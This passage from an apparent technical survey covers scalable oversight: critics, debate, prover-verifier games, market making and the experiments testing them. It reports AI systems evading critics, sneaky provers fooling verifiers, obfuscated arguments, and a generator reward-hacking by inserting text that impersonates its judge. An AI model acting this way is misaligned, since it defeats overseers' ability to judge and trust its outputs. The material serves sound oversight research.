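In two-dimensional tests, an ordinary GAN and a version without $K$ produced good samples but flat critics, while the new critics recovered the shape of the data. But the entropy of a neural generator is hard to compute, so Dai and colleagues had to approximate it. With one approximation, the critic rated the rarer of two clusters as more likely, although it made up only 10% of the data. The second approximation was more accurate, but it relied on distances between images, which mean little in high dimensions. For photographs they used the first and tested only the quality of the images, so the evidence that such a critic works as a checker comes from small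 problems.

Even an exact density measures only how typical an output is, so an overseer who used it to judge quality would rate a common mistake above an unusual but correct answer.

Fu and colleagues keep the expert's reward instead. They build the learner's own probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking an action into the critic:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Here $D$ is the probability that the action came from the expert, and only $f$ is learned. When the learner matches the expert, $D$ is ½ everywhere, so $e^{f}$ must equal $\pi(a \mid s)$. This makes $f$ the logarithm of the expert's probability of that action. If the expert turns left 80% of the time and right 20%, $f$ is −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right. The developer can discard $D$ and keep $f$.

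This $f$ still only describes what the expert did in one environment. If a path is later blocked, it goes on rewarding the old route. The difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour, since adding $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$ to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged for any function $h$, where $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ the discount on future rewards. Fu and colleagues give this ambiguous part a network of its own:

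$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

If the environment has no randomness and the true reward depends only on the situation, $g$ recovers that reward up to a constant, subject to a technical condition on how situations connect. In the reported experiments, the method imitated about as well as Ho and Ermon's in the original environment and did much better after the environment changed. None of the three language-model systems uses this form of critic.

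A simpler way to keep the critic useful is to train it on a second task, in which labels rather than the game determine the right answers. Zhao and colleagues also trained their energy-based critic to recognize handwritten digits from 100 labelled examples. Training it against a generator lowered its error rate from 1.36% to 1.04%.

### Testing a critic with inserted faults

Whatever the objective, a developer can measure how informative a critic is by giving it outputs whose faults are known:

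1. Collect outputs that people or a program have confirmed to be sound.
2. Insert one fault into each of half of them, and record its kind and place. Make harmless edits to the rest, so that the critic cannot succeed by noticing that someone has edited the text.
3. Run the critic on all of them in random order.
4. Count how often it raises an objection to flawed outputs and to sound ones. On flawed outputs, also record whether it named the inserted fault.
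5. Divide the first rate by the second. This is the likelihood ratio of an objection. Do the same for silence, and repeat the calculation for each kind of fault.

Suppose a critic objects to 150 of 200 flawed outputs and 20 of 200 sound ones. An objection then multiplies the odds of a fault by a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.10, or 7.5, and silence multiplies them by 0.25/0.90, or 0.28. A critic that objects to everything finds every inserted fault, but its objections have a likelihood ratio of 1, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. If the critic objects to none of the 200 sound outputs, the developer should not treat the ratio as infinite, because the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

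OpenAI's CriticGPT is the best-known critic trained on deliberately inserted faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) had people add bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The critic caught more bugs than paid reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that weren't there. People working with the critic reported fewer nonexistent problems than the critic did alone.

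RLAC's more recent detection rates instead measure the share of the critic's proposed tests that exposed a real error in what the generator wrote that round. This share falls if the critic gets worse or the generator makes fewer mistakes. The frozen critic could not change, so its rate fell from 42.3% to 33.9% entirely because the generator's code changed. Wu and colleagues found that the generator had partly learned to avoid detection by writing simpler or shorter programs. Running each critic on the same set of faulty programs would separate changes in the critic from changes in the generator.

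Inserted faults can also be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the developer should add some faults that people have found in the model's real outputs, including ones that earlier critics missed.

### Saved critics and held-out critics

Saving critics from several stages of training requires only storage. An early critic may detect faults that the last one no longer detects, although the generator was trained to get past both. The faults found during training are often more useful than the critics. In a system like RLAC, every confirmed fault comes with the output that contained it and the check that proved it, so the developer can rerun the checks on each new version of the model.

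A held-out critic never contributes to the generator's reward, so the generator isn't trained to get past it. The developer must also avoid using it to choose between saved versions of the generator, because picking the version it flags least favours outputs that happen to exploit its blind spots. A held-out critic may also share the training critic's blind spots if both started from the same model, so it should come from a different model or learn from different faults. OpenAI applies a similar principle to a model's written reasoning. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes keeping automated graders from seeing the chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

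The drawback of holding out a critic is that the generator does not learn from it. If the critic finds a serious fault, the developer can leave the fault in place or train against it, but training against it makes the critic less independent. The drawback is greatest when the held-out critic is the best one available, because the generator then trains against a weaker opponent.

A developer can limit the loss by rotating critics. The developer keeps one critic out of training, uses it to assess the current version, and then adds it to training for the next version. Each new assessment needs a fresh critic, and the developer should run the inserted-fault test on it before trusting it when it reports no faults.

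## Designing a game from which a human judge can learn

Developers can insert faults to measure how much a finished critic can tell an overseer. Before training, they can also check whether the game gives its players a reason to inform the judge, the person or weaker model who must reach a verdict. This depends on whose payoffs are opposed. A speaker cannot help the judge if its payoff is the negative of the judge's, but two speakers whose payoffs oppose each other can help if the judge can check some of their claims.

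### A speaker opposed to the judge

A prize is behind the left or right door with equal probability. A speaker, who knows where it is, says "left" or "right", and the judge then opens one door. The judge gets +1 if she finds the prize and −1 if she doesn't, and the speaker gets the opposite.

Let $a$ be the probability that she opens the left door after hearing "left", and $b$ the probability that she opens it after hearing "right". If $a$ is larger than $b$, she tends to believe the speaker, who does best by lying. Her average payoff is then

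$$\tfrac12(2b - 1) + \tfrac12(1 - 2a) = b - a,$$

which is negative. If $b$ is larger, she tends to do the opposite of what she hears, so the speaker tells the truth and she averages $a - b$, which is negative too. Her best choice is $a = b$, which means ignoring the message and averaging 0.

Once the listener ignores the message, the speaker has no reason to make it depend on the prize, and if it doesn't, the listener has no reason to pay attention. This is a babbling equilibrium, in which the message is independent of what the speaker knows and the listener does what she would have done without it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT notes on communication, explains that a babbling equilibrium always exists when messages don't directly affect payoffs and can't be checked. In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives both players the same payoffs as babbling.

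Most speakers are only partly opposed to their listeners. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a speaker who knows a number, such as the quality of a product, and wants the listener's estimate to be somewhat too high. They proved that at equilibrium the speaker reveals only a range that contains the number. Wolitzky's formula gives the possible ranges when the number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and each player wants to minimize the squared difference between the listener's estimate and the estimate that player prefers. A speaker who wants the estimate to be 0.01 too high can use up to seven ranges. One who wants it to be 0.1 too high can use at most two, below 0.3 and above 0.3. If the speaker wants it to be 0.25 or more too high, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the message reveals nothing about the number.

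### Two speakers opposed to each other

Now two speakers know where the prize is, and the judge still wants it. One speaker gains a point if the judge opens the left door and loses a point if she opens the right, and the other has the opposite payoffs.

If the judge can't check anything, the second speaker doesn't help her. She doesn't know where the prize is, so her response to a pair of messages can't depend on its location. The speakers therefore play the same zero-sum game whichever door hides the prize, and a zero-sum game has only one value. At equilibrium, she opens the left door equally often whether or not the prize is there, so she finds it half the time.

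The outcome changes if each speaker can show the judge an unfakeable photograph. Whichever speaker gains from the truth will show it, so the judge always finds the prize, even if she knows nothing about the speakers' motives. Economists distinguish these two situations. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum between cheap talk, where speakers can lie freely, and verifiable disclosure, where they can withhold facts but not lie.

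Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition brings out all verifiable facts. They found that a sophisticated, well-informed decision-maker may not need competition. For example, a seller can either prove a product's grade, from 1 to 5, or stay silent. If buyers assume that silence means grade 1, sellers of every better grade will prove it. But if buyers assume that silence means grade 3, sellers of grades 1 and 2 will say nothing. A second speaker who also profits from the sale won't correct these buyers, but a rival seller will. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition isn't generally enough to protect a naive listener, although it can be if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed.

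Adding speakers can even do harm if speakers lose something by presenting evidence. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that, under some conditions, each speaker then discloses less when the others disclose more, which can leave the listener worse off. A penalty on the length of a model's arguments could impose this kind of loss.

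If the speakers' payoffs are not opposed, the judge can also use a threat. Wolitzky describes a judge who takes an action that both speakers dislike whenever their reports disagree, which makes honest reporting an equilibrium. She can't do this in a zero-sum game, because whatever hurts one speaker helps the other.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models through a game between opposed speakers:

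1. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the debate and decides who said the most useful true things.
4. The winner's gain is the loser's loss.

The proposal depends on lying being harder in this game than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues consider this an empirical question, but they show how it can hold even when the judge could never work out the answer herself. In one of their examples, which involves counting primes, one model, the answerer, gives a number, and the other, the challenger, disputes it.

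There are six primes from 1 to 16, but the answerer says seven. It then has to say how many are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to seven. The challenger picks the half with the wrong figure, and they repeat the process on that half.

| Range in dispute | Claimed primes | Claims for the two halves | Challenger picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 9–16 |
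| 9–16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 15 |

The judge now only has to check whether 15 is prime. For a range of about a million numbers, the debate would take 20 rounds. If the answerer had said six and given true figures throughout, the challenger would have lost whichever range it picked.

To see how far this goes, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some power of the question's length. If one model supplies a proof and $H$ checks it, they can settle the problems in the class NP. With two debaters who alternate for polynomially many turns, the answer to question $q$ is yes if

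$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1.$$

In words, there is an opening statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement, and so on, until $H$ accepts. Problems of this form make up PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. They include perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

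The theorem assumes that the debaters play optimally, however much computation this takes, and that the judge applies $H$ without error. Irving and colleagues therefore call it an analogy. They also point out that two models can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody can reveal the coin, for the same reason that the judge with two doors needed a photograph.

Later theory suggests that debate needs little of the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any problem debate can decide, the number of places the judge must check in the transcript need only grow with the logarithm of the question's length. A harder limitation is that most questions lack rules like those for counting primes. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that a two-player zero-sum game can be seen as a debate about who wins it, but that few problems naturally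 take this form.

### Where the judge finds the answer

If training succeeds and the challenger can refute any false answer, the answerer gives only correct ones. The judge then learns from the answer itself. The answerer wins every debate, whether the correct answer is yes or no, so its win rate carries no information about the question. The challenger's objections are also uninformative, because a correct answer gives it nothing true to object to, and any objection the rules require will be false. Irving and colleagues therefore say that once training is over, the models can stop after stating their answers.

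Unfortunately, training that has failed completely can look the same from outside.

| Challenger's ability | Answers | Objections the challenger can prove | Answerer's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can refute every false answer | All correct | None | 100% |
| Can refute no false answer | Possibly wrong | None | 100% |

The difference is what the challenger would have done with a false answer, which the inserted-fault test can show. Even a challenger that passes the test may get worse later. Irving and colleagues describe how training could become unstable in this way if the models learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to a dishonest opponent.

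A GAN's critic also provides no more information at equilibrium, but it was the only part of the GAN that the overseer could have queried. In debate, the overseer wants the answer itself.

The rules can also make one player argue for yes every time, so that the verdict indicates the answer. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), one player's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts, and the other's is one minus that probability. The side with the correct answer gets the higher expected payoff, even if its computation is limited.

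### Prover-verifier games

A developer can also train the judge. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) pairs a powerful but untrusted model, the prover, with a weaker, trusted one, the verifier. The verifier's payoff rises with the probability it gives to the correct answer, and the prover's payoff rises with the probability the verifier gives to "yes". Their interests therefore agree when the correct answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no".

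In one of their examples, the question is whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends a location, and the verifier looks there. If there is no plus sign, the prover can only send the location of the patch that looks most like one, and a good verifier rejects it. Such a verifier has two properties:

- Completeness: if the correct answer is yes, some prover can always convince the verifier.
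- Soundness: if the correct answer is no, no prover can convince it.

Whether training leads to such a verifier depends on which player commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues analysed eight possible orders, which fall into four groups.

| Order | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Verifier commits before the prover and before the question is known | Always complete and sound |
| Both commit at once, before the question is known | May be complete and sound, but the verifier may also ignore the prover |
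| Prover commits, then the verifier, then the question appears | Prover conveys nothing |
| Verifier commits after seeing the question | Verifier always outputs the answer to that one question |

When the prover and verifier commit to their strategies at the same time, they can get stuck in a bad equilibrium called babbling, in which the prover sends meaningless locations and the verifier ignores them. Neither gains by changing strategy alone. If the verifier instead commits first to checking locations, the prover's best reply is to send true ones whenever there are any, and both do better than if the verifier had ignored them.

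A prover that commits first does best by hiding what it knows. Suppose half the images contain a plus sign and the verifier can't find it unaided. If the prover's messages carry no information, the verifier assigns "yes" a probability of ½, and the prover's loss, $-\log p(\text{yes})$, is 0.69. If half the messages raise that probability to 0.8 and the other half lower it to 0.2, the average loss is 0.92, because the low probabilities add more to a logarithmic loss than the high ones subtract.

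The theorem for a verifier that commits first assumes that the verifier's network can represent a complete and sound strategy. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) proves a similar result for its own version of the game. Neither theorem guarantees that training will find the equilibrium. Anil and colleagues proved that gradient steps converge, but only for a very simple problem and a starting point near the equilibrium.

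### Market making

In debate, the judge chooses between positions. Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed a game that instead estimates what she would believe after hearing every relevant argument. For a yes-or-no question, it works as follows:

1. A predictor states the probability that the judge will finally answer yes.
2. An adversary writes an argument meant to change this prediction as much as possible.
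3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new prediction. These steps repeat until the predictions stop changing.
4. The judge reads all the arguments and gives her final belief.

The predictor's reward depends on how closely each prediction matched the judge's final belief, and the adversary's reward depends on how far each argument moved the prediction. Hubinger compares the adversary to a trader who bets on an event they can influence. Suppose a share costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if the answer is yes. A trader with an argument that would raise the probability of yes to 60% can buy shares before making the argument and earn an average of 20 cents on each.

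Once the predictor has learned what probability the judge will finally assign, it outputs that probability immediately, and no argument changes it. The adversary then gets no reward for any message, so it may write anything, and the judge learns nothing from what it writes. Hubinger would keep the predictor and discard the adversary. But the predictor only forecasts the judge's belief. If a false argument would permanently persuade her, the predictor should forecast her mistaken belief.

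The adversary must also maximize only its reward for the current step. Otherwise it could move the prediction from 0.5 to 0.8 with one argument and back to 0.5 with the next, receiving a total reward of 0.6 for no overall change.

In the comments on Hubinger's proposal, Rohin Shah objected that market making is weaker than debate because its judge must work out the answer from the arguments herself. If she can add only two numbers at a time, a debate about the sum of 1,000 numbers takes about ten rounds, since a challenger can point to the wrong half each round. In market making she has no reason to trust a claim about half the list, so she needs roughly 1,000 steps. Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own answers about shorter lists, which training would already have made reliable. Shah answered that outside arithmetic it is often unclear which question is simpler,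 and that two wrong answers can then support each other.

Shah also argued that the adversary may gain by withholding evidence. In a simple example, the two models can see a coin that the judge can't, and it has landed heads. If the adversary always reveals the coin, the predictor gives the right answer from the start and the adversary earns nothing. If the adversary reveals it only half the time, the judge's probability of heads will end at 1 or ½, so the predictor gives 0.75, and either outcome then moves the prediction by 0.25. Hubinger replied that an adversary which exploits its influence on earlier predictions isn't focused on the current step in the sense he requires, but he acknowledged that nobody knew whether training could enforce that focus. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) has since taken up market making for systems of several language models.

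### Obfuscated arguments

The case for debate assumes that a debater who knows an answer is wrong can find the mistake in the argument for it. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that this assumption often failed when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong somewhere, although neither knew where.

RSA-2048, a huge number whose prime factors nobody knows how to find efficiently, illustrates the problem. A quick test shows that the factors exist. The dishonest debater says that there are none and supports this with two claims: there is no prime factor below some number $X$, and there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but a debater who could always tell which one could factor the number.

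The honest debater needs a long proof that the test is reliable, and its opponent can reply that the proof probably contains a mistake. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, a debater who trusts it, and another who doubts it without naming a flaw. If she accepts every argument in which nobody can name a flaw, obfuscated arguments win, but rejecting them all would also defeat honest arguments that are long and delicate.

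Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, because the judge might learn that finding mistakes in the proof of a test is easier than finding factors. The judge had no obvious sign of this kind in their physics arguments.

Checking steps at random helps only with robust arguments, whose conclusions survive a few wrong steps. If one wrong step ruins a 1,000-step argument, 20 random checks find it 2% of the time. If it takes 100 wrong steps to overturn the conclusion, the same 20 checks find at least one of them about 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computation, a judge can trust only arguments that are robust in this way or small enough for the debaters to find any flaw.

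Another response is to make the debaters write out the full argument in steps a person can judge, as doubly-efficient debate does. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is often impractical because the version a person can judge may be far too long for the model to produce, even if the model's own computation was short.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the mistake:

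1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The program draws one combination at random, using these probabilities, and works out whether it would make the original claim true.
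5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with the estimator's probability for that subclaim. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

In each round the prover gains, and the estimator loses,

$$\rho^{-k}\, s\,(z - \hat p).$$

Here $\hat p$ is the estimator's earlier probability, $z$ is 1 if the draw or the human judgement makes the claim true and 0 if not, and $s$ is +1, −1 or 0 for "too low", "too high" or "about right". Because $k$ counts down to 0, the stakes rise as the game approaches the human judgement when the constant $\rho$ is above 1. The prover also gets a small initial reward if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability.

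Under these rules, the prover no longer gains by making an obfuscated argument. Suppose a false claim has ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator reports that the main claim is false and gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, with exactly one false. These figures are consistent, so the prover can't gain by comparing them. If it instead picks a subclaim and argues that 90% is too low, it has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, which averages to zero.

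The estimator could give the same figures when all ten subclaims are true. An honest prover then gains 0.1 from the human judgement. This gain has to exceed what the prover lost at the start, when the estimator called a true claim false. Whether it does depends on $\rho$, which measures the argument's stability. An argument is $\rho$-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$ whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. An argument that needs all ten subclaims has $\rho = 10$. With this value and one round of splitting, the initial reward is only 0.01, so the estimator loses more by lying than it gains.

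Arguments that combine many pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. If 80 of 120 studies are positive, a critic would have to overturn a quarter of the positive ones to remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4, not 120.

Their theorem has two parts, for an argument with $d$ levels of subclaims. If the prover can answer every subclaim and its argument is $\rho$-stable, it can get an average payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any estimator. And against any prover there is an estimator, with limited extra computation, that holds the prover's average payoff to

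$$\frac{\text{share of questions the prover answers correctly}}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ can be made small at the price of more computation. A prover that has to commit first therefore does best by answering correctly. The prover's average payoff is informative here, unlike the win rate in ordinary debate, because a good estimator makes it fall with the prover's accuracy. A developer can use it to tell whether training worked, but only if the estimator is close to its best response.

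### What the new protocol leaves unsolved

The word "avoiding" in the title is too strong, because a judge still can't distinguish a correct but unstable argument from an obfuscated false one. The protocol rejects both, which is safer than accepting both but loses correct answers that the models can identify. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of unstable arguments, since one false step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a program check proofs and using debate for claims based on noisy evidence.

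The theorem also does not provide a training method. Its proof shows that a good estimator exists by building one through a series of corrections, but each correction uses the true answers, so nobody can carry out the construction in practice. Ordinary training would still have to find such an estimator. The bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims per round, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. Unstable arguments also weaken the training signal. The number of debates needed to detect the signal grows like $\rho^d$, which for five levels is about 1,000 if $\rho$ is 4 and 100,000 if $\rho$ is 10.

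An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects it by defining stability through the probability of error in each subclaim separately, instead of through conditional probabilities. The guarantee covers only average performance over many questions, and it assumes that the human judgements in the last round are correct. If people make the same mistake consistently, the prover learns to give the answers that follow from it.

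### Questions to ask of a new design

A hospital might train one model to summarize patients' records and another to point out errors in the summaries, with a nurse as the judge. The hospital can use the theory to work out what to settle before training.

The summarizer should commit to a summary before the critic replies, and during training the critic should be updated several times for each update of the summarizer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend this for their prover and estimator, so that the prover always trains against an estimator whose response is nearly the best possible. The nurse should also fix her rule for accepting objections before training begins. If she adjusts it as the models learn, all three may settle into babbling, where the critic writes noise and the nurse ignores it.

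The developer should ask what the judge can check. She can compare a dose with the patient's record, but she can't check whether the patient described a pain accurately. If objections about the pain can win, the critic will learn to make them whether or not they are true. The developer should also ask how many checkable facts a conclusion depends on, and whether one undetected error among them would overturn it.

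If a critic that has found a fault receives the same payoff for staying silent as for reporting it, the human judge can't rely on its silence as a sign that there are no faults, however capable the critic is. The developer can check the payoffs for this problem.

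## Testing whether the judge learned: experiments with debaters and provers

Rewarding the players for informing the judge does not guarantee that she learns anything. The players may never find the intended strategy, or they may find a way to persuade her of something false. Researchers have tested this with people and language models as judges. Opposed advisers usually help the judge if they know something she doesn't. It is less clear whether developers need to train a critic to oppose or can just prompt it to, and two studies from 2026 support different answers.

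### What a test has to compare

A full test needs four arrangements, each of which adds one thing to the one before.

| Arrangement | What it adds |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | – |
| The judge with one adviser | Advice |
| The judge with two opposed advisers, or with an answer and a critic | Opposition |
| The same, after the players have trained to win | Training |

In the arrangement researchers call consultancy, a single adviser argues to the judge for an assigned answer. Researchers usually assign the correct answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right half the time. If a judge scored 65% alone, 50% with the adviser and 60% with two debaters, debate would have beaten consultancy, but the judge would still have done best without any help.

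The judge's accuracy is also different from the accuracy of the model in training. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and the judge accepts 30% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are right only 42% of the time, which is worse than a coin flip, but they still work as a reward because a correct answer receives three times as much reward on average as a wrong one. Once a model answers 95% of questions correctly, a judge who accepts everything is right 95% of the time without learning anything from the debate.

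### Evidence that only the debaters can see

Irving and colleagues' original proposal for debate included a first experiment using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Two players saw an image and argued for different digits, one of which was correct. They took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a network trained to recognize digits from a few random pixels. The first column of percentages shows how often the judge was right with random pixels, and the other columns show how often the honest player won.

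| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column allows for the possible advantage of choosing between two digits instead of ten, because the liar played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and needed to win only one. Committing to a digit in advance hurt the liar because it could no longer change its answer during the game.

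The players in this experiment chose pixels by searching through possible games with full access to the judge, not by learning, so the results describe nearly optimal play. They also couldn't fake a pixel, just as the speakers couldn't fake the photograph.

Later experiments replaced the image with a long text that only the debaters could read. The judge answered multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts that short debates did not help in early tests, but that a 2023 experiment found debate better than a single adviser when the text was hidden from the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) then used language models as debaters. Model judges answered 76% of questions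 correctly after a debate, compared with 48% without one, and human judges answered 88% correctly, compared with 60%. Choosing more persuasive arguments for the debaters made the judges more accurate.

Much of this benefit may come from the debaters having text that the judge can't see. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) extended the comparison to tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the judge sees the same material as the debaters. On these tasks, judges with a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered alone.

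### Debaters with no hidden text

When there is no hidden text, an adviser can help only by being better at the task than the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a prompted critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. This is expected, because a critic that can't recognize wrong answers will object to correct ones just as often.

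Carro and colleagues tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Some people chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Others, instead of reading a debate, questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements. The study analysed 507 human decisions in total. It also used language models as judges, two of which are in the table.

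| Judges | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| People | Debate, then a related question | 51% | 58% |
| People | Single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people | Debate, then a weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

The gain in the first row probably overstates the benefit of opposition. The people who read a debate started below chance, while those with a single adviser started slightly above it. If people in the debate group had only given up mistaken beliefs and guessed, their accuracy would have risen from 41% towards 50%. The two groups' final scores differ by only 9 points, and 58% is not much better than guessing between two statements.

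The evidence that the benefit carries over to related questions is even weaker, with a p-value of 1.0. The weighted vote did better, but no way of combining language-model judges significantly improved their accuracy. In panels of similar models, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a correct answer than to adopt one.

### Training debaters and provers to win

The debaters in these experiments followed prompts and had not been trained to win. Such training could make the judge less accurate if it improves debaters' ability to mislead more than their ability to inform. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested this on reading comprehension by training models on debates they had held against themselves. Each debater had to defend a wrong answer half the time. The judges, which were also language models,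 answered more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy.

The comparison between debate and a single adviser depends on how easily the judge believes the adviser. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, the judge in earlier work believed its single adviser about 90% of the time. Such a judge is right only half the time if it believes correct and wrong advice equally often. Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained a judge whose confidence matched its accuracy, and debate still had an advantage.

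In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover to solve mathematics problems in two roles. The helpful prover wrote correct solutions that a smaller verifier should accept, and the sneaky prover wrote wrong solutions designed to fool the verifier. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), people with limited time found the solutions easier to check after this training. This was true of the helpful prover's solutions, but people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's.

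The clearer solutions were also less often correct than those of a model trained only for correctness. To avoid this loss of accuracy, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose first training a solver for correctness, then training a second model to rewrite its solutions to be easier to check, without changing the answer.

### A prover that hardly moved

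Prover-estimator debate provably rewards an accurate prover, but the proof doesn't show how to train one in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried reinforcement learning on questions from QuALITY. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. When the players reached a simple enough subclaim, a stronger language model replaced the human judge, checking the subclaim several times and taking a majority vote.

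Both players started as copies of the same Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and further runs used models with 3 and 8 billion. The estimator trained on the stronger model's verdicts after every batch of debates. Its loss was the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability it gave and the truth (1 or 0). The prover trained only after every fifth batch, so it got about 20 updates in a run of 100 batches.

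In the run with the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the starting model barely changed. With the larger models, the estimator's Brier score still fluctuated widely and the prover's reward stayed near zero. The run with the 8-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 batches.

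The results don't support Guan and Hou's claim that the agents exploit the estimator's weaknesses or "collapse into non-informative equilibria". The prover hardly changed its strategy, and Guan and Hou note that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. In an equilibrium, the prover couldn't gain by changing its strategy, but the results don't show whether it could have.

In their sample debate, the estimator gave every subclaim a probability near ½, which suggests that a prover that knew which subclaims were true could have gained from the estimator's errors. Either the players were not at an equilibrium, or the prover could not tell true subclaims from false ones. To find out which, a developer could freeze the estimator and train a more capable prover against it for much longer, as in the tests of exploitability.

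Guan and Hou also call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale, although they list small models, shallow debates and limited computation among the likely causes. They describe two baselines, a model that answers directly and an ordinary debate, but report no results for either. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that this training procedure failed with these models, but doesn't show whether other rules would have worked better or whether larger models could learn the game. The game was not zero-sum, because the estimator was trained to lower its Brier score while the prover was rewarded separately, based on the debate's outcome.

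### Debate against a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used more capable models and got a more favourable result. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model's judgments determine the reward. Their generator, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, solved difficult mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each final answer was correct, and the generator's reward $r$ was the share of votes in its favour.

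In the debate version, the same network also played a critic. The critic read the solution and wrote an objection, which the judge read before voting. The critic received a reward of $1 - r$, and the judge stayed frozen. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers only to measure the results and to train a third version for comparison.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | Afterwards |
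|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Held steady |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. Kenton and colleagues consider the last column more important than the 2-point gain, because a developer without true answers would not know when to stop training. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising as its accuracy fell. The generator had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them.

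To find out whether the judge's verdicts stayed informative, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$(a - b)\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{q\,(1-q)}}.$$

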